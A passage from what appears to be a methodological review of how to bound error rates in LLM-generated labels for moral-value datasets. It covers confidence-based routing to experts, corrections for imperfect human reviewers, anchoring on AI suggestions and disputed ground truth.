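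The confidence scores may account for only a small part of the gain. When Gligorić and colleagues added so much random noise that the scores barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones, the gain on the global warming task fell only from 43% to 41%. They attribute this robustness to the choice of λ. They also warn that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the estimate worse than one from a plain human sample.

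None of their tasks involved morality, but the method suits studies of how often a moral value appears. A team that wants to know the share of dilemmas involving care can use the human labels to correct the machine-made total directly, without first bounding the label error rate.

### Sending uncertain labels to experts

A team can use human labels to correct the dataset as well as to measure its error rate. In the dataset of 10,000 labels, 400 of the 480 errors are among the 2,000 hard labels. If experts relabelled all 2,000 correctly, the error rate would fall from 4.8% to 0.8%. Relabelling 2,000 random items would remove only about 96 errors.

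Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, turn this into a procedure with a guarantee. The team chooses a limit on the final error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 5% in their tests. Each machine-made label comes with an uncertainty score. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Experts label a random sample of items.
2. For each possible cutoff, the team calculates an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that is both wrong and at or below that uncertainty.
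3. It finds the lowest uncertainty score at which this bound exceeds the limit.
4. Experts label every item with that score or a higher one, and the team keeps the machine-made labels for the rest.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. As the cutoff rises, the dataset keeps more machine-made labels, so the number of remaining errors never falls, and there is a single point at which it first exceeds the limit. The procedure fails only if it sets the cutoff above that point, which can happen only if the upper bound there was too low. A valid 95% bound is too low at most 5% of the time. The team can examine thousands of cutoffs without a Bonferroni correction because only one of them can cause a failure.

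When the scores are poor, people must check more labels. The table gives results for a 5% limit on the error rate. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its confidence, while an older image model, ResNet-152, labelled the photographs.

| Task | Error rate of the machine-made labels | Share that experts did not have to label |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% |
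| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 60% |

If the model's uncertainty scores had perfectly identified its errors on misinformation, experts would have had to label only about 14% of the items. Instead, they had to label 82%. On ImageNet, the model's error rate was slightly higher, but experts had to label only 40%, evidently because the uncertainty scores were much better.

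Trusting every label above some fixed confidence leaves experts fewer items to label but is much riskier. On global warming, experts who labelled only the items with a stated uncertainty of 10% or more would have skipped 63% of the dataset, but the final error rate would have been 10.1%. Candès and colleagues got better results by correcting the scores for groups of items where the model was too confident or not confident enough. For political bias, this raised the saving from 14% to 17%. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, with retrained uncertainty scores, raised it to 42%.

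The limit applies to the whole dataset, including the items that experts labelled. Suppose the team keeps only 1,000 machine-made labels in a dataset of 10,000 items. A 5% limit allows 500 errors, so half of those machine-made labels could be wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the error rate among the accepted machine-made labels. Its method compares each label's uncertainty with that of known wrong labels and accepts only labels that look unusually certain. A 5% limit would then allow about 50 errors among 1,000 accepted labels. This guarantee holds on average over many datasets, so a single dataset may exceed the limit. Candès and colleagues guarantee, with a stated probability, that a single dataset stays within their limit.

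Both methods leave in place the errors that the labelling model was confident about. Closely related models seem especially likely to repeat those errors, which is the worst case for a ranking of models. A repaired dataset with a 2% error rate could therefore distort a ranking more than an unrepaired one whose 2% of errors are scattered at random.

### Confident mistakes on moral items

A model's stated confidence is more useful on some tasks than on others. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it stated higher confidence, on all three subjects. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had GPT-5 judge which of two stories was more like a third. It agreed with people 81% of the time overall and 92.8% of the time when it reported the highest confidence. That is a clear improvement for a fairly subjective task, but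 it still leaves 7.2% disagreement. If 80% of a dataset's labels had that error rate, they alone would push the overall rate above 5%.

Other results are worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions was largely unrelated to whether they were right. Models were also more confident in their own answers. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when a user supplied the answer but as high as 60% when the model did. A team might therefore get better confidence scores by presenting each label as somebody else's. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The models' next-word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones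 much better.

The evidence gives little reason to trust a model's confidence on moral questions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' choices in moral scenarios with those of people. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models agreed with people comparatively often, but gave high probabilities to their choices even where most people chose differently. On a measure of indecision, they scored 0.2 or less, while people scored 0.6. Because these models are rarely undecided, a team cannot use their confidence to find the dilemmas that divide people. However, the study compared choice probabilities with human opinion and did not test whether stated confidence predicts label errors.

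Agreement between several models may be similarly unreliable. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also asked people and models for the reasons behind their ethical labels. The models weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently from people, even where their labels matched the human majority. If several models share such a tendency, they can all agree on a verdict that people would reject.

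People also tend to keep their moral ratings when asked to reconsider a disagreement with a model. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable an action was in the situation shown in a picture, and had to confirm their rating if it differed from a model's by at least one point. This happened for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and the annotators changed their rating in only 6.9% of those cases. Some may have kept their first rating out of habit, but most of the differences were probably not slips. If those annotators' ratings were the standard, a model's labels would have been wrong in most of the disputed cases, however confident the model was.

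A team can test whether low confidence predicts errors in its own labels. If reviewers check 100 high-confidence labels and 100 low-confidence ones, error rates of 1% and 20% would be easy to tell apart. If the two rates are similar, later checks should use a simple random sample.

Even when a model's confidence is a good guide to which labels are wrong, reviewers still have to check a random sample of the confident labels. Suppose experts correctly relabel the doubtful 20% of a dataset, and the error rate for the whole dataset must stay below 2%. The other 80% must then have an error rate below 2.5%, and to show that, reviewers must check 119 randomly chosen labels from that group and find no errors.

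## Mistakes made by the human reviewers

Every bound so far limits the share of labels that reviewers would reject. That share equals the error rate only if reviewers never overlook a wrong label and never object to a right one. Reviewers might reject nothing in a sample because the labels were good or because they checked carelessly.

### From rejected labels to wrong labels

Suppose the standard is the settled verdict of an expert panel, and ordinary reviewers try to apply it. Let *s* be the share of wrong labels that they reject, and *f* the share of right labels that they reject by mistake. If the error rate is *p*, the share of all labels that they reject is

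*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The first term counts wrong labels that reviewers caught, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

For example, suppose reviewers reject 8 of 200 labels, or 4%. If they catch 80% of wrong labels and reject 3% of right ones, the estimated error rate is 1.3%, and about six of the eight rejected labels were right. With the same 80% catch rate, the estimate rises to 5% if they never reject a right label and falls to zero if they reject 4% of right labels.

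A team that only wants an upper bound can ignore false alarms. For a given *q*, the error rate is highest when *f* is zero, so *p* is never more than *q*/*s*. If reviewers reject none of 100 labels, the upper bound on *q* is 3.0%. The bound on the error rate is also 3.0% if the reviewers are perfect, but it rises to 4.9% if they catch only 60% of wrong labels. To rule out an error rate of 5%, perfect reviewers have to accept 59 labels in a row. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong labels have to accept 99, and those who catch 30% have to accept 199.

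### Why reviewing more labels is not enough

These calculations treat *s* and *f* as known, which they rarely are. Suppose a team knows only that its reviewers catch between 60% and 90% of wrong labels and reject between 1% and 3% of right ones. If they check the whole dataset and reject 4% of it, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 5.1%. That range comes entirely from uncertainty about *s* and *f*, so checking more labels cannot narrow it. If the 4% comes from a sample of 200, the upper bound on *q* is 7.1%, and the error rate could be as high as 10.3%.

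When the team has estimated *s* and *f* from separate samples, the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

Var(*p*) ≈ [Var(*q*) + *p*² Var(*s*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*f*)] / (*s* − *f*)²

Only Var(*q*) shrinks as reviewers check more of the dataset. When reviewers can barely tell right labels from wrong ones, *s* and *f* are close together, so the denominator is small and every term grows.

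*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, gives this formula and a worked example. A language model sorted about 4,000 records into two classes, and people reviewed about 100 of them to estimate the model's error rates. The model had put 56.4% of the records in the positive class. The corrected figure was 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If Indeed had known the model's error rates exactly, the interval would have extended about 3 points on each side instead of nearly 19, so running the model on a million more records would have helped very little. Indeed treated the reviewers' verdicts as the truth and corrected the model's mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies when the reviewers make the mistakes.

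### What ValuePrism's reviewers could have missed

The human check of ValuePrism was unusually large, but its result still depends heavily on how good the reviewers were. Sorensen and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge the values, rights and duties that GPT-4 produced for about 3,000 situations. There were seven per situation on average, or roughly 21,000 items in total. All three crowdworkers approved 91% of the items. They also judged each item's valence (whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either), and all three approved 87% of the valences.

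An error-free dataset could have produced almost the same figures. Reviewers rejected the items in 3% of individual votes. If three independent reviewers each reject 3% of good items by mistake, all three approve 0.97³, or 91%, of the items, and about 9% get at least one objection. Reviewers rejected the valences in 5% of individual votes. By the same calculation, 14% of the valences would get at least one objection, and 13% did.

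Sorensen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, of 0.04 for the items and 0.12 for the valences. They explain that kappa is often low when nearly all votes are the same, which is true but probably not the whole explanation. If 3% of the items had been wrong, and reviewers had caught 60% of those while rejecting 1% of the good ones, kappa would have been about 0.38 with nearly the same approval rate. A kappa of 0.04 means that the objections were scattered almost at random. Either there were very few bad items, or the reviewers did not recognise them.

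The table shows three combinations that fit both the 3% of votes that were rejections and the kappa of 0.04, if the three votes on an item are independent given whether the item is right or wrong.

| Wrong items that a reviewer catches | Right items that a reviewer rejects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 33% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 12% | 1.7% | 13% |

With 21,000 items, the sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point, but the error rate could still be as low as 0.3% or as high as 13%. The low end seems more likely because the question was lenient. Reviewers judged whether a value was relevant, and they could approve one they did not hold themselves. However, they also read GPT-4's explanation of why each value mattered, and a fluent explanation may have led them to drop some valid objections.

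### Majority and unanimity

A team with three reviewers per label has to decide how many objections make a label wrong. For ValuePrism, this choice changes the error rate several-fold. Even allowing for rounding, a majority of reviewers rejected at most 2% of the items, while 9% lacked unanimous approval. The gap is large because there were barely more objections than items that drew one, so nearly every contested item had exactly one objector. For the valences, a majority rejected at most 4%.

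If the three reviewers make their mistakes independently, a majority of them catches a fraction *s*²(3 − 2*s*) of the wrong labels, and at least one reviewer catches a fraction 1 − (1 − *s*)³. The same formulas with *f* in place of *s* give the fractions of right labels wrongly rejected. The table shows the results for reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong labels (*s* = 0.6) and reject 3% of right ones (*f* = 0.03).

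| A label counts as wrong if | Wrong labels caught | Right labels rejected | Share rejected when 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer rejects it | 60% | 3% | 4.1% |
| At least two of three reject it | 65% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Any of three rejects it | 94% | 8.7% | 10.4% |

A majority rule removes most false alarms but does little to catch errors, and it can even catch fewer than a single reviewer would. If each of three reviewers catches only 30% of wrong labels, a majority catches 22%, because two people have to notice the same mistake. Requiring all three to approve a label catches far more errors but also raises many false alarms.

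A sensible compromise is to send any label that a reviewer objects to to a second stage, where experts or the reviewers themselves discuss it. Nahum and colleagues had two experts judge 222 items separately and then discuss their disagreements. The experts agreed on 76% of the items before the discussion and 93% afterwards, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Higher agreement does not prove that the final verdicts were right, since one expert may simply have persuaded the other. Wrong labels that nobody questions would also stay uncorrected, because they would never reach the second stage.

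Having three reviewers also helps less than the table indicates if all three overlook the same kind of mistake, and adding more people like them will not reveal it. Seeing the machine's label before judging can cause reviewers to overlook the same kind of mistake.

### What happens when reviewers see the machine's label

The clearest evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In its main part, five people tagged each of 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about vaccination, choosing any of 20 themes that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". One group saw no suggested tags. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as plain text, one as text that named AI as the source, and one already highlighted on the form.

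| People who chose GPT-4's tag | Working blind | Seeing the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

If the majority's judgment is taken as correct, a blind check would have found that 60% of GPT-4's tags were wrong, while a check by people who could see the tags would have found 13% to 19%. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the answer key came from people who had seen its tags. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from another group, who had seen Llama's suggestions.

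Some of this increase may be legitimate. With 20 themes to remember, people working blind probably forget some that fit, and a suggestion reminds them. The experiment had no independent standard to separate useful reminders from undue influence, so the true error rate could lie between the two results. But the suggestions did change what a researcher would conclude. The blind group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while people who had seen GPT-4's tags as plain text applied it to 19. The suggestions also didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per quotation when working blind and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

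Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers, and experts might resist suggestions better. The task was deliberately ambiguous, but moral labels are similarly ambiguous. The effect of suggestions is probably weaker when reviewers choose from only six values and are less likely to forget one, but a team should not assume that it disappears.

Even when a question has an objective answer, people accept many wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had made up the suggestions and planted errors in some. The experiment measures *s* for several kinds of mistake, but not the effect of showing a suggestion, because everyone saw one. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category.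 They caught only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules they'd been given to spot. In one table, the suggestion was right but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

Mistakes in moral labels are probably more like misapplied rules than typing errors. If reviewers reject none of 100 labels, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.6% when they catch 82% of errors and 9.5% when they catch 31%.

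Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. This half rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones, so the choice of reviewers can change the result of a spot check.

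A review form can make rejecting a label as easy as approving it. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a model's label but makes them select one themselves from the full list of options, which takes the same effort whether they agree or not. This improves on Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no buttons, but it may not be enough. In two of Schroeder and colleagues' groups, people saw the suggestions as text and had to select every tag themselves, and most still followed GPT-4's suggestions.

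### Measuring how many mistakes reviewers make

An ordinary spot check provides little information about *s* because it contains few wrong labels. If the error rate is 2%, a sample of 200 labels has about four wrong ones. A team can instead plant wrong labels among the real ones, without telling the reviewers which ones are planted, and count how many the reviewers reject.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes fairly few labels. If reviewers catch all of 14 planted errors, the team can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of such errors. Catching all of 29 would raise that to 90%. Reviewers will usually miss some. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 planted errors and reject none of 200 real labels. Splitting the 5% risk equally between the two estimates gives a lower limit of 66% for the share of errors caught (*s*) and an upper limit of 1.8% for the share of real labels rejected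 (*q*). The upper bound on the error rate is then 2.8%, compared with 1.5% for perfect reviewers.

Measuring the false-alarm rate *f* requires many more labels, all confirmed as right by an expert panel. Reviewers would have to accept 299 of these in a row to show that they reject fewer than 1% of right labels. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point would take about 1,100. Most teams would do better to set *f* to zero and report a cautious upper bound on the error rate.

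Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Randomly chosen values will create absurd labels that anybody would notice, so the estimate of *s* will be too high. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the kind of error made a large difference. Where several models voted on each label, one good source of planted errors is the values that a single model proposed and experts rejected. These are mistakes that a language model has actually made, though they leave out the ones that all the models would make.

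Reviewers might also become suspicious after seeing several planted errors. Beck and colleagues tested something similar by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people judged the next seven.

Blind labelling, which Zhang and colleagues used, removes the machine's influence on the reviewer. But a reviewer who chooses "authority" might also have accepted the machine's "care", so counting every mismatch as an error raises *f*.

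A team can measure how much seeing the machine's labels influences reviewers by randomly dividing its sample between reviewers who see the labels and reviewers who don't. An effect as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found would show up with about 20 labels in each half. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 5% and 10% would require about 430 labels in each half.

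Reviewers can also do both, first choosing a label without seeing the machine's and then saying whether the machine's is acceptable. The team then learns how often reviewers chose a different label and how often they found the machine's label unacceptable. Choosing first may also protect reviewers from the machine's influence, as it perhaps did for the *MM-SCALE* annotators, who seldom changed a rating when a model disagreed.

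### When thoughtful people disagree

All of these methods need labels whose correctness is already settled. A moral label is wrong only relative to a standard, so *s* and *f* are undefined until someone chooses one. Changing the standard can make judgments that were counted as correct count as mistakes.

Even in medicine, the labels used to judge reviewers can be disputed. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an imperfect AI system. Judged by the labels in the public collection that supplied the images, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it. Three radiologists, one fully qualified and two in training, then regraded the images and found 23 of them impossible to classify. Judged by the radiologists' grades for the other 27, the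 students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The radiologists also saw arthritis in five knees that the collection listed as healthy, so a student who spotted it there was wrong by the collection's labels but right by the radiologists' grades.

The radiologists' own verdicts were open to dispute. Before discussion, their agreement on whether a knee was diseased had a kappa of only 0.38. Baltay and colleagues describe their panel as a competing reference rather than a proven improvement.

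One way to set a standard for moral labels is to use the majority view of a named population, such as adults in one country. A label is then wrong if most of those people would reject it, whatever the truth about morality may be. This makes the error rate measurable, but the majority of a few reviewers may disagree with the majority of the population. If 80% of the population would accept a label, the majority of five randomly chosen people will reject it about 6% of the time. If 55% would accept it, the majority of five will reject it 41% of the time, and a team would need about 270 people for their majority to match the population's 95% of the time. The method therefore needs far more reviewers for contested labels than for labels that most people agree on.

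Researchers must choose what to ask reviewers as well as whom to ask. In a separate study, Sorensen and colleagues asked more than 600 people in the United States whether they agreed with 683 of the values, rights and duties in ValuePrism. On average they agreed 81% of the time, although crowdworkers had judged 97% of such items to be good. The crowdworkers suggested a missing value 0.35% of the time, while participants in the separate study said their perspective was missing 30% of the time, though many of them did not say what it was.

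The alternative is to report how people's judgments are distributed and not call any label wrong. Everyone agreed that a person's responsibility for their own belongings is a reason to prevent theft, but only 8% agreed that tenants might owe their landlord a tip out of gratitude. If a dataset included these percentages, users could decide which labels to trust, for example by dropping every label with less than 50% support or studying the divided cases separately. A team can still put an upper bound on the share of labels with less than, say, 25% support, because each label either has that much support or doesn't. But the team needs enough people per label to estimate the support, and it has to say who those people are. Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests, but their participants all lived in the United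 States.

### When a model can replace an annotator

Some researchers avoid defining a correct label by asking whether a model is as good as another human annotator. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Unlike earlier tests, it allows different people to label different items.

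The test needs about as many items as a typical spot check. In simulations where the model was more accurate than the simulated people, it passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. For each case where a model passed with 300 items, they found the smallest number of items with which it would still have passed. They averaged these numbers for each model, and the median of the averages was 111. This median therefore describes only successful replacements.

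None of this shows that 111 items are enough to bound a dataset's error rate. A model passes if it is about as good as a typical annotator, who may make many mistakes. In CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs whose correct labels are known, individual people were right 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least that accurate and none of the 36 that were less accurate. It worked as intended, but a model with a 6% error rate could pass, which would be too high for a team that tolerates only 5%. In the hardest simulations, a model could count as better than the people while mislabelling about a quarter of the items.

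One of the 20 datasets is Scruples, a collection of moral judgments. Agreement between people was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha. Replacing one person with a Gemini model raised it to between 0.43 and 0.45, while some small models lowered it to about 0.1. The Gemini models therefore agreed with the people at least as well as another person would have. But when people agree this little, a model that does so can still have a high error rate by any single standard.

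A model can also pass by agreeing with the larger group when people are divided. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views. Models that matched the larger group usually passed, while models that matched the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated. When both views matter to a study, they suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.
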